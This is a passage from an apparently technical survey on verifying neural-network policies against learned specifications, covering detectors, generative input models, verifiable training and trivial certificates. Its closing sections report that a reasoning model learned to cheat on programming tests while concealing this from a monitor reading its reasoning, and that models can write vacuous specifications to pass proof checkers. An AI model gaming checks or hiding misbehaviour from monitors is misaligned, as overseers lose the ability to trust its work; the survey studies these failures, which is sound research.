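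The traffic-sign images measured only 16 by 16 pixels, and each detector had only three hidden layers of about five neurons. Xie and colleagues believe the traffic-sign proofs succeeded because of the low resolution. A proof of this kind would also succeed if the detector never output "yes", so success alone doesn't show that the detector works.

They also excluded unrealistic inputs using an autoencoder, a learned model that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike the training data. The verifier's counterexamples often looked like random noise without this filter, and the ones they showed with it looked much more like digits.

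In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues worked with a larger network, developed by Audi, that takes camera images and outputs the next point a car should drive to and the direction it should face. They trained a detector for roads that bend to the right. The detector takes as input the values of neurons near the end of Audi's network instead of the pixels, so the verifier can skip the earlier layers.

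Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the detector recognises a right-hand bend, but they could not prove that it never suggests going straight ahead in such a bend. The proof assumes that the neurons' values stay within the ranges they had on the training data, so a monitor has to check this while the car is driving. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the detector was barely better than random guessing. They suggest that the network's late layers had already discarded the information the detector needed.

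Sharing neurons also makes the detector dependent on the network it helps to check. If fog causes the early layers to miss a bend in the road, the detector receives the same faulty values and may miss it too.

### Generating realistic inputs

A generative model can define the set of inputs by producing them. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, used this to describe changes such as fog, which are hard to express as limits on pixels. Their generator takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, and outputs an altered version of x. The property is:

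for all z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ, the classifier gives the altered image its correct label

The verifier joins the generator to the classifier and treats z as the input. The table shows how many of 100 images the verifier could prove the property for within 20 minutes each.

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Digits, slant | 76 | 4 | 0 |
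| Photographs, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the same δ can allow a small change in one generator and a large change in another. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included a set of queries based on this method about slanted digits.

For a policy that uses a camera, a generator can stand in for the camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) introduced this approach for the taxiing aircraft. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) explains that the 2021 researchers made verification feasible by shrinking the images from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in grey, which reduced each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. They then replaced the generator with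 a smaller network that imitates it, so the proof applies to an approximation of the generator, which is itself only a model of the camera.

Besides the aircraft's position and heading, the generator takes two numbers that have no clear physical meaning, which makes it hard to tell what conditions a proof covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces such numbers with physical quantities that affect an image, such as lighting, so that a range for each quantity describes a definite set of conditions. Its model reproduced unseen images more accurately than earlier generators with up to 130 times as many parameters.

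Akinwande and colleagues tested their verification procedure on a car that brakes for an obstacle. An earlier verifier had left 38% of the starting states unsettled with an older generator and grey images, and their procedure settled all of them. It settled more than 80% with colour images and their own model. As with any closed-loop proof, the guarantee holds for the real car only as far as the model is accurate.

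### Boxes around sentences

The competition's sentence classifiers work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes from sentences. Each input set is a box around the embeddings of several rewordings of a sentence. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) studied how well such regions match the meanings they should represent.

Most points in a region of embedding space don't correspond to any sentence. A very small region around one sentence's embedding is easy to verify, but it may not contain the embedding of any other sentence. A larger region covers more rewordings but is harder to verify. Boxes drawn around the embeddings of actual rewordings covered more rewordings and were easier to verify than regions of a fixed shape.

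Casadio and colleagues also rotated the boxes to fit the embeddings more tightly. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the embeddings lie along the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1. An unrotated box around them has an area of 1, while a rotated box of width 0.1 has an area of about 0.14.

A region can also contain sentences that do not belong there. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to reword "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" This rewording drops the question of whether the user is talking to a machine. If its embedding lies inside the region, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies it.

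### Patterns of neuron activity

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) took the specification from the network under test. For each digit, they found the ReLUs that were nearly always active or nearly always inactive on its training images. These ReLUs and their states form the digit's pattern, and the property is that the network labels every input with the pattern for 1 as a 1.

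Geng and colleagues wanted to cover new images. Most image proofs cover only tiny changes to a known image, but two pictures of the same digit usually differ by much more than that. They report that regions around the training images covered none of the test images. Their pattern for the digit 1 covered 959 of 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, and Marabou proved the property for every input with that pattern.

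The table shows their counts summed over all ten digits. The first column gives the share of training images on which a neuron had to behave the same way to be included in the pattern.

| Agreement required | Test images (of 10,000) that fit their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,749 | 208 |
| 99% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 95% | 2,924 | 1 |
| 90% | 778 | 0 |

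A lower threshold adds more neurons to the pattern, so fewer images match it. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, a 2024 follow-up, looks for patterns with as few neurons as possible.

Geng and colleagues blame some of the wrong matches on misleading labels, since people also find those images hard to tell apart. But taking the specification from the network itself creates a more basic problem. If the network treats a certain style of 7 as a 1, those images may fit its pattern for 1, and the proof will still succeed. The pattern describes what this network treats as a 1, which is useful but doesn't show that the network is right.

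### Formulas from examples or instructions

Learning can also produce a formula that people can read. For example, an algorithm can look for a rule that all the recorded runs in a set of demonstrations obey. If someone demonstrates the office robot's rounds only on days when the conference room is empty, the recordings contain no evidence that the robot should stay out when the room is busy, and the inferred formula may omit this rule.

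Specifications can also come from existing software. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) presents SpecTRA, a tool that derives specifications for networks in computer systems from reference algorithms. Its developers argue that people can check these specifications against their knowledge of the field and that, unlike activation patterns, the specifications also apply to networks other than the one under test.

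A language model can also translate an instruction into temporal logic. For the instruction to stay out of the conference room whenever it is busy, the correct formula is:

□(busy → not conference)

If the translation puts the bracket in the wrong place, the result might be:

(□busy) → not conference

This formula only requires that the robot not start in the conference room if the room will be busy forever. A robot that enters during a meeting an hour later still satisfies it. Someone who knows the notation can spot this mistake by reading the formula, but nobody can find a detector's errors by reading its weights.

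### Where the failures can be

Any of these specifications can accept unacceptable states or reject acceptable ones. Let G be the set of states that the learned specification accepts, and T the set of states that are truly acceptable. If the rule is about actions, the state includes the policy's action. The proof shows that the policy always stays in G, so every failure lies in G \ T, the part of G outside T.

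For the stop-sign rule, G \ T contains the cases in which a stop sign is present, the detector outputs "no", and the car does not slow down. Suppose 5% of test images contain a stop sign and the detector misses 2% of those signs. Images with a missed sign then make up 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 of all images, so at most one image in 1,000 leads to a failure. This figure understates the risk because most images contain no stop sign, and the car could still fail to slow down for one stop sign in 50.

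Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that a relevant input occurs and the detector misses it. They conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ if the network also behaves safely on any training examples the detector missed. In the stop-sign example, 1 − γ would be 99.9%.

A learned specification can also reject an acceptable state. This error does not create a safety risk in itself, but it can make a proof fail. For example, if the detector mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign and the car rightly drives on, the verifier will report a counterexample.

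The policy may also do the right thing when the detector fails. If the car slows down for 98% of the signs that the detector misses, failures occur in 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002 of images. But if both networks learned from photographs taken in summer, both may miss signs covered in snow, and the failure rate could be close to the full 0.001. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the specification on different data.

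### When the policy leaves the test data behind

The figure of 0.001 comes from test data, and the policy may visit different states. To see how much this matters, let d(s) be the probability of state s in the test data and p(s) its probability when the policy is running. Let R be the largest value of p(s)/d(s) for any state in G \ T. The probability of a failure under the policy is then:

P(G \ T) = Σ p(s) = Σ [p(s)/d(s)] · d(s) ≤ R · Σ d(s) = R × 0.001

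The sums run over the states in G \ T. For continuous states, p and d are probability densities and integrals replace the sums, but the result is the same.

| Largest ratio R | Upper bound on the share of failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 500 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

At a ratio of 1,000, the upper bound on failures is 100% of the policy's states, so the bound is uninformative. The ratio is infinite if the policy can reach a wrongly accepted state that has zero probability in the test data.

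Suppose the hospital robot's specification comes from an obstacle detector that sometimes misses glass doors. The developers test the detector on the same number of images from each of 50 corridors, only one of which has glass doors. In that corridor, the detector wrongly accepts 5% of the states, which is 0.1% of the whole test set. If the robot works only in that corridor and visits its states evenly, each state is 50 times as common as in the test data. The failure rate can then be 5%, which equals the bound. If the robot's route within the corridor keeps it close to the doors, the rate can be higher.

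Large ratios can arise quickly because the policy makes a series of choices. For example, developers might collect test data by letting a robot turn left or right at random at ten junctions, with every sequence of turns leading to a different room. Each run then has a 1 in 1,024 (2^10) chance of ending in any given room. A policy that always takes the same route ends every run in the same room, so the ratio for that room is 1,024. If the detector is wrong about only that room, it correctly classifies 99.9% of the final rooms in the test data but is wrong at the end of every run of the policy.

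Even with a ratio of 1, small error rates add up over time. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, a 500-step run averages half a failure, so up to half of all runs could contain at least one.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. The policy might never reach the states that the specification gets wrong, in which case there are no failures. But to show this, the developers would have to know which states those are, and for a learned specification they usually don't.

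### Average accuracy and worst-case proof

A learned specification makes the argument depend on testing again, because its accuracy is normally measured as an average over a sample. The proof still covers every input in the set that the learned specification defines, but that set is known to be correct only on average.

Average accuracy can reveal little about the worst case, as an experiment by Wu and colleagues illustrates. They trained two digit classifiers by different methods and measured their accuracy on slanted images from the generator, which was 78.7% for one and 79.5% for the other. They then took images that each classifier had originally labeled correctly and tried to prove that no slant up to δ = 0.1 could make the label wrong. The proof succeeded for 37.0% of images with one classifier and 73.8% with the other. A detector or reward model with good average accuracy could have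 the same hidden weakness.

Verifiers also search inputs that no test set contains. Cheng and colleagues found that if every pixel could take any value, the counterexamples were always images that experts would reject, such as ones without texture. The detector's output means very little on such images. Filters like the autoencoder help exclude them, but a filter is another learned part of the specification. If it rejects a realistic image, the proof does not cover that image.

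A more accurate specification may be too large to verify. According to *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), existing methods for properties that contain networks rely on solvers that cannot handle large networks with many inputs. This gives developers a reason to use small detectors and simplified generators, as in the taxiing study, even if larger ones would match reality better.

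### The case for writing the specification by hand

A hand-written specification also has a set G \ T, and the density-ratio argument applies to it too, but people can read the rule and work out what it omits. If the hospital robot's rule mentions only collisions, a reader can see that it does not protect patients from being startled.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry argue that developers should not try to specify a perception network at all. They should specify the behaviour of the whole system, which is often much easier. For a self-driving car, the rule could be:

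□(moving → distance to the nearest object > Δ)

No part of this specification is learned, and it does not mention stop signs or pixels. For the network inside the system, they think an approximate specification inferred from examples is good enough to guide testing.

Manganaris and colleagues add that logical formulas can express multi-stage tasks more concisely than reward functions or demonstrations. They also point out that reward functions are prone to reward hacking, and that a robot trained on demonstrations may overfit to them.

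But a readable rule can still be wrong. A car that never leaves its garage satisfies the distance rule, and one that parks neatly between two others may violate it. SpecTRA argues that the quality and relevance of expert-written specifications, including those in the verification competition, remain unclear. In the ACAS Xu study, one of the ten hand-written properties turned out to forbid acceptable behaviour.

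Even if the rule for the whole system is written by hand, the proof may still depend on a learned model of the environment. To prove the distance rule for a car that steers by camera, the verifier needs a model of what the camera will show in each position. For images, this is usually a trained generator like those described above. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry accept that learned models may be necessary, and argue that verification has to account for the models' uncertainty.

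Learned specifications are most justified when a requirement would otherwise be left out. Nobody can write down every stop sign, so a hand-written specification might omit them. A learned detector that misses 2% of signs is an improvement, because the proof covers the other 98%. Learning a rule that fits in one line, such as a minimum distance, would add errors without any obvious benefit.

### Can sampling settle how good a learned specification is?

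Defenders of learned specifications can reply that accuracy is measurable. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, proposed testing a generator by searching for the closest image it can produce to each real altered image. The remaining error was 0.11 for digits that had been rotated, moved or skewed, and 0.005 for colour photographs with effects such as blur. A mathematical formula that includes all the changes would have an error of zero.

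Wong and Kolter also proved that training a certain kind of generator well enough makes this error small. Wu and colleagues, who used the same kind of generator, caution that the conditions for this result may not hold in practice. They want people to check the generated images and the counterexamples as well.

Developers can also avoid the density ratio by sampling states that the policy visits. If they pick one random state from each of 3,000 independent runs, and people judge all of them acceptable, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This bound requires no assumption about the original test data. Akinwande and colleagues similarly trained their image model on simulated runs of the controller, so that the data came from states the controller was likely to reach.

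Like other statistical guarantees, this one is weak for rare failures. People would have to judge about three million states to show that failures are rarer than one in a million. The result also applies only to this policy in this environment, so the developers would have to start again after retraining the policy.

The proof still has some value even though the same sample tests the policy directly, because it rules out every failure that the specification can detect, including those too rare to appear in any sample. The sample is then needed only for mistakes in the specification. Developers can also look for those mistakes before running the policy, for instance by testing the detector on thousands of photographs of glass doors, which is much safer than testing the robot on real ones.

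## What happens when a policy is trained to pass the verifier?

In the previous section's examples, developers finished training the policy before they ran the verifier. Verifiable training instead includes the verifier's bound in the training objective. The resulting network is easier to verify, but it may be less capable, or it may pass the check without doing what the developers wanted.

### Putting the bound into the loss

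Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly it does on the training data. Verifiable training adds a second term:

**loss = (1 − κ) × task loss + κ × penalty on the verifier's bound**

Dual and bound-propagation verifiers calculate an upper bound on the violation, and the penalty falls as this bound falls. A weight κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the penalty and the task loss. Training can follow the gradient of the bound just as it follows the gradient of the task loss.

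Take a version of the small network from the section on dual verifiers, with x between −1 and 1:

y = a·ReLU(x) − a·ReLU(x)

The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic can only prove that y ≤ a. If a starts at 1 and the property is y ≤ 0.25, the proof fails. The penalty then lowers a to 0.25, and the proof succeeds without any splitting. The network is now easier to verify, but it still outputs 0 for every input.

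Something similar can happen with real controllers. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) compares two policies for a simulated unicycle, one trained with a heavy penalty on loose bounds and one with a very light penalty. The policies steered almost identically, but CROWN computed much tighter bounds on where the unicycle could go for the policy trained with the heavy penalty.

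The verifier has to recalculate its bound for every training example, so a slow search for good multipliers is out of the question. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, trained a second network to guess the multipliers instead. At each step, their method:

1. runs the main network, the predictor, on a batch of examples;
2. feeds the predictor's internal values and the correct labels to the second network, which outputs multipliers;
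3. turns the multipliers into a bound with the dual formula;
4. adjusts the second network to lower the bound, and the predictor to lower the whole loss.

Mistakes by the second network don't make a proof wrong, because any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound and a bad choice only makes it looser. Errors in a learned specification, however, change the property being proved.

The learned multipliers helped only a little. With all multipliers fixed at zero, which amounts to interval arithmetic, the team proved that an attacker could cause errors on at most 5.00% of handwritten digits. The best second network lowered this bound to 4.44%. Later that year, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used interval arithmetic alone. Interval arithmetic gives very loose bounds for most networks, but training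 can adapt the network until they are tight, as it did with a. Developers usually begin with no allowed change to the input and widen the range gradually, because applying the full penalty early can make training unstable.

### The gains and the price

The first results on small colour photographs showed the same pattern as later work. Dvijotham and colleagues compared three ways of training similar networks, allowing each pixel to change by up to about eight brightness levels.

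| Training | Errors on unchanged photographs | Errors under attack | Errors the verifier could not rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.3% | 99.99% | 100% |
| On attacked images | 39.0% | 68.1% | 100% |
| With the verifier's bound | 51.4% | 67.3% | 73.3% |

Training on attacked images gave nearly the same resistance to attack as training with the bound, but none of that resistance could be proved. Training with the bound made proof possible, but the resulting network got half of the unchanged photographs wrong. About half of the extra errors also appeared in the network trained on attacked images, which suggests that they come from the robustness requirement itself. The rest seem to come from the bound.

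More recent methods reduce the drop in performance by using the bound less strictly. SABR calculates interval bounds for a small box inside the allowed range, placed where an attack does the most damage. MTL-IBP mixes the loss from the bound with the loss from an attack. Neither training loss is a guaranteed limit on the true worst case, but this doesn't matter, because a sound verifier checks the finished network on the full range.

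In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned several methods with the same automated procedure. These are some of the best combinations they found. Certified accuracy again counts only correct labels that the verifier proved no allowed change can alter.

| Images | Allowed change per pixel | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
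|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30% of the brightness range | intervals | 98.5% | 94.0% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 2 levels | intervals | 71.4% | 55.5% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 2 levels | SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 8 levels | intervals | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 8 levels | SABR | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 1 level | MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% |

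Modern networks with ordinary training label well over 95% of the ten-class photographs correctly, so the loss of accuracy is still large. The figures are also somewhat inflated because the team followed common practice in the field and chose its settings using the same images on which it measured accuracy. Results were worse when it used separate images for the two steps.

For changes of two levels, the newer methods clearly improve on older ones. For changes of eight levels, Kaulen and colleagues found that progress since the first interval-trained networks has been marginal and that well-tuned older methods are still competitive. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports further gains in certified accuracy from training one network to imitate another, although a rival imitation method generally kept more ordinary accuracy.

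For policies, the drawbacks of training to pass the verifier vary much more from task to task. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, trained controllers for simulated cars and drones with a penalty on bounds from α,β-CROWN. They first trained each controller until it was provably safe for one step, then for two, and so on. Starting states that came close to failing stayed in the training data so that further training would not invalidate earlier proofs. If some starting states still failed, they trained extra controllers for those states.

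The table compares these controllers with the best results from five other methods that train for safety without a verifier. The best figures for steps and reward may come from different methods.

| Task | Steps proved safe, other methods | Steps proved safe, with the bound | Reward, other methods | Reward, with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 8 | 80 | 383 | 214 |
| Driving around moving obstacles | 13 | 50 | 393 | 401 |
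| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 14 | 50 | 411 | 401 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 8 | 50 | 374 | 364 |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 4 | 15 | 145 | 122 |

The reward hardly changed in three of the five tasks, and for driving around obstacles it was the highest of all. The reward for lane following fell by more than 40%. The paper does not explain why, so it is hard to say whether the controller became too cautious or the extra training damaged it in some other way.

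### Why looser bounds can train better networks

In practice, a tighter bound is often a worse guide for training, even though it is closer to the true worst case. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit classifier with several relaxations. In the table, a higher tightness score means the relaxation proved more about an ordinary network.

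| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| CROWN with intervals for the hidden layers | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The team proved that if one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, a perfect training algorithm would do at least as well with the tighter one. It could always choose the network that was best under the looser relaxation, and the tighter relaxation would give that network at least as good a bound. Worse results with the tighter relaxation must therefore come from how training searches for good weights.

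One cause is that some bounds jump as the network's weights change. Consider a network with one weight w, an input x between −1 and 1, and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1. For any w up to 1, the smallest possible output is 1, and interval arithmetic gives exactly this bound. CROWN also gives 1 when w is zero or slightly negative, but when w is slightly positive it uses a different line under the ReLU and its lower bound becomes w. At w = 0.1, the bound is 0.1. Gradient-based training to raise the bound will increase w, although decreasing w to 0 would raise the bound to 1.

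The other cause is that some bounds are very complicated functions of the weights. An interval bound is piecewise linear in the first layer's weights. CROWN's bound can be a ratio of two polynomials in those weights, and for a network with three layers of 100 neurons the worst-case degree is 60,000. Such a function can have many local minima where training gets stuck. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one problem usually made another worse, and none of the modified versions beat interval arithmetic.

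Later work supports their explanation. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps and shallow dips. In one comparison, this raised the certified accuracy of CROWN-style training from 90.0% to 91.9%, compared with 91.2% for interval arithmetic without smoothing. Smoothing made interval training slightly worse. Tight bounds can therefore outperform intervals once the search is easier, though here by less than one percentage point.

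### Losing ability because the bound favours simple functions

Interval training also has a drawback, which Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, traced to cancellation. Suppose two hidden values are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the output is their sum. The x₂ terms cancel, so the output is 2x₁. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the output lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4 because it treats the two hidden values as independent. A penalty on the bound therefore pushes the network away from computations in which terms cancel.

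This restricts what the network can compute. Mao and colleagues proved that if interval bounds are exact for a two-layer network with no ReLUs and no zero weights, then for any two inputs and two outputs, the signs of three of the four effects determine the sign of the fourth. For example, if raising x₁ raises both outputs, and raising x₂ raises the first output, then raising x₂ must also raise the second. Such a network therefore can't output both the sum and the difference of two inputs. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs can vary independently.

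Real networks have ReLUs and do not need exact interval bounds, so they are less restricted. In experiments, though, interval training still brought networks close to this extreme. Methods that use smaller boxes did so less and performed better, and wider networks also helped. *CTBENCH* (2024) also found that reducing this pressure tends to produce better certified networks, especially when the allowed changes are small, but that reducing it carelessly can make them worse when the allowed changes are large.

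Developers can at least detect a loss of ability by comparing the network's ordinary accuracy or average reward with that of a network trained without the bound. They can then decide whether the proof is worth the loss. The specification and the proof are both still correct.

### Passing without doing the job

If a specification only prohibits collisions with walls, a robot that never moves satisfies it. Training a policy to pass the verifier can then make staying still the best policy under the training objective, even when a useful policy would also be safe.

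Suppose κ is 0.5 and the penalty equals the bound whenever the bound is above zero. A policy that drives safely to its target has a task loss of 1, but the verifier gives it a loose bound of 6. A policy that stays still has a task loss of 5 and a bound of 0, because its behaviour is so simple. The total losses are 3.5 for driving and 2.5 for staying still, so training favours staying still. If a tighter verifier gave the same driving policy a bound of 2, its total loss would be 1.5 and training would favour driving.

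The image classifiers avoid this problem because their specification includes the task. A classifier that always answers "7" gives the same answer however the pixels change, but it fails the specification on every other digit because the specification requires the correct label for each image. On handwritten digits, Dvijotham and colleagues set κ to 1, which removes the task loss, and their classifier still labeled 98.8% of unchanged test images correctly.

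In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained decision-tree policies on two tasks that differ in a similar way. They started with policies that had failed verification, traced each violation back to the states that led to it, and began half of the new training runs in those states. In the first task, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the property required it to reach the top within 200 steps. None of the 12 original policies passed. After this training, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof for every starting position, and the average score rose from 84 to 92.

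The second task was to balance a pole on a cart, and the property was staying within safe limits for 200 steps. The average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93, but the average score fell from 496 to 423. König and colleagues suspect the score fell because the extra training stopped at step 200, whereas the score counts 500 steps. If so, the policies got better at the part of the task the property covers and worse at the rest. Most policies' scores hardly changed, since the median was still 492.

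Certificate functions can be trivial too. If a developer requires only that V is never negative and never increases from one step to the next, the constant function V(x) = 5 passes for every policy, including one that drives a cart off its track. The Lyapunov conditions given earlier exclude this function because they require V to be zero at the target and to shrink by a fixed proportion everywhere else.

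A barrier function h must be negative in every dangerous state and must not fall too quickly wherever it is zero or above. If h is −1 everywhere, the first condition holds and the second never applies. The verifier correctly returns "proved", but the certified safe set is empty. Developers can prevent this kind of vacuous proof by also requiring h to be at least zero in every starting state.

Some certificates are nearly trivial because they cover very few states. For the cart that halves its distance to the centre at each step, V(x) = 1000|x| satisfies the Lyapunov conditions, but with the level ρ set at 1 it covers only starting positions within 0.001 of the centre. *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning* (2019) warns that training a safe set can settle on a very small one. This risk is relevant to methods such as that of *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with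 Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), which trains the controller and its certificate together until Marabou finds no more counterexamples. The loop can guarantee that the final certificate is valid, but its usefulness depends on the conditions and the region the developer chose.

Developers can often anticipate these failures by asking how a policy could pass the verifier while doing as little as possible. They can also watch the finished robot and see that it isn't moving.

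### Exploiting the errors of a learned specification

A policy can also do its job well, satisfy the specification and still be dangerous, because the specification accepts behavior it should reject. This is the degenerate solution that Leike and colleagues warned about. The requirement may be exactly right, with the error in the trained model that represents it, unlike in the case of the motionless robot.

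Suppose the hospital robot can choose among 1,000 routes between two wards. A hundred of them are unsafe shortcuts, each faster than any safe route. A learned specification accepts every safe route and rejects 98 of the unsafe ones, so it classifies 99.8% of routes correctly. Training samples some routes at random and keeps the fastest one the specification accepts. If the specification accepts none of them, the robot stays where it is.

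| Routes tried | Chance of an unsafe route, no specification | Chance of an unsafe route, learned specification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 65% | 2% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 18% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 86% |

In every row, a verifier could prove that the robot takes only accepted routes. The search becomes more thorough from one row to the next, while the specification gets no worse. A thorough search for the fastest accepted route ends at one of the two routes that the specification wrongly accepts. These two routes make up 0.2% of the test data but 86% of the robot's trips, so the density ratio from the previous section is more than 400.

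The example depends on the two wrongly accepted routes scoring well in the search. If they were slow detours, the search would not select them and the robot would be safe. Whether real mistakes score well depends on the task, but some plausibly would. For example, a detector that misses a glass door classifies it as an open passage, and a route through such a passage is often the shortest.

Verifiable training can also push a policy directly towards mistakes. The penalty falls when the learned model outputs a smaller violation, whether the robot has moved away from an obstacle or has only approached it from an angle at which the detector misses it. If the second takes the robot less time, training will steer the policy towards it.

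A verifier may still protect against some loopholes. It requires the learned model to accept the policy's behaviour for every input in X, so a policy cannot rely on the detector getting one freak sensor reading wrong if it works properly on all the readings around it. The policy can exploit only mistakes that cover a whole region. A detector that misses glass doors in general makes this kind of mistake, so the protection is partial at best.

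Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would settle how serious this is. Researchers would need to train one policy to pass a formal check against a learned specification and another without the check, then compare how often each breaks the true requirement. The study by Wu and colleagues comes closest, because a ReLU network replaces the equations of motion in every task. Their controllers had a perfect safety record in 500-step simulations, but the team did not test whether any of them exploited differences between the network and the physics it approximates. The evidence on exploitation therefore comes from neighbouring fields.

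### What happens with reward models

The best-studied case is a language model that learns to score well on a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far such training can go before it makes the answers worse. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, then optimised answers for a proxy's score and scored those answers with the large model.

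At first both scores rose. With more optimisation, the proxy's score kept rising while the large model's score levelled off and then fell. This is reward-model over-optimisation. One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one the proxy liked best, and for this method the true score closely followed the formula:

true score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. For this method, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. By d = 4 it has fallen back to its starting value. The formula fitted for reinforcement learning is similar but includes a logarithm.

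Proxies with more parameters or more training data allowed more improvement before the decline. In the experiments, adding a penalty for moving away from the original model, a common precaution, had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty did not give a better true score for the same amount of movement.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The problem therefore does not depend on one training algorithm. With these methods, quality sometimes began to decline before training had gone through the data once.

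*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) studied a learned check that works more like a specification. A model solved programming tasks and sometimes cheated on the tests, often saying so in its written reasoning. A second language model read this reasoning and flagged the cheating. The team then penalised flagged answers during training, but this only partly taught the model to stop cheating. The model also eventually learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning, so the monitor no longer caught it.

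These results make exploitation of learned specifications likely enough to plan for, but we can't infer from them how common it would be. A reward model's score has no upper limit in this kind of training, so a policy can always gain by finding a stranger answer. A specification has a threshold, and in Wu and colleagues' method the penalty disappears once the bound shows that the controller is safe. After that, only the task reward can push the policy towards a loophole, as the incentive to find a faster route did in the hospital. Language models also have vastly more possible outputs than a small robot controller, and so more places to find errors. The reward models in these studies scored individual answers, without the kind of proof over a region of inputs that might have excluded isolated mistakes.

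### What happens when models write their own specifications

Verified software is a comparison case with real proofs. In languages such as Dafny, Verus and Lean, a programmer writes a specification next to the code, and a tool checks a proof that the code meets it. Language models can now write the specification, the code and the proof. If training rewards only a successful check, a model can get the reward while proving very little.

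A natural specification for a sorting function is that its output must be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no elements out of order. To rule it out, the specification must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input. A model could also write a specification that is true of any program, or one that assumes something impossible. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the checker accepts any code and the proof is again vacuous.

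Developers of such systems treat reward hacking as a practical problem. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) describes a system that improves by learning from its own verified programs. To prevent reward hacking, its developers added a separate stage that removes programs and specifications that don't match the original task. Without such a filter, a trick that passes the checker once can enter the training data and spread.

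Weak specifications also appear when nobody has trained a model to exploit the checker. *VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on writing code, specifications and proofs in Lean. The best model's specifications accepted the right results and rejected the wrong ones in only about half of the tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, but the result shows that a specification can easily be wrong by accident. *CLEVER* (Thakur and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by requiring a model to prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by people.

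This case resembles policy training in that a formal checker gives the verdict and the verdict is correct. But the language model writes the specification it has to satisfy, whereas a robot's developers would normally train the obstacle detector separately and keep it fixed while the policy learns. The faults also differ, because a specification that omits the elements of a list is incomplete, like a rule that covers only collisions. A detector that misses glass doors instead represents the right requirement inaccurately.

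## How can loopholes in a learned specification be found and closed?

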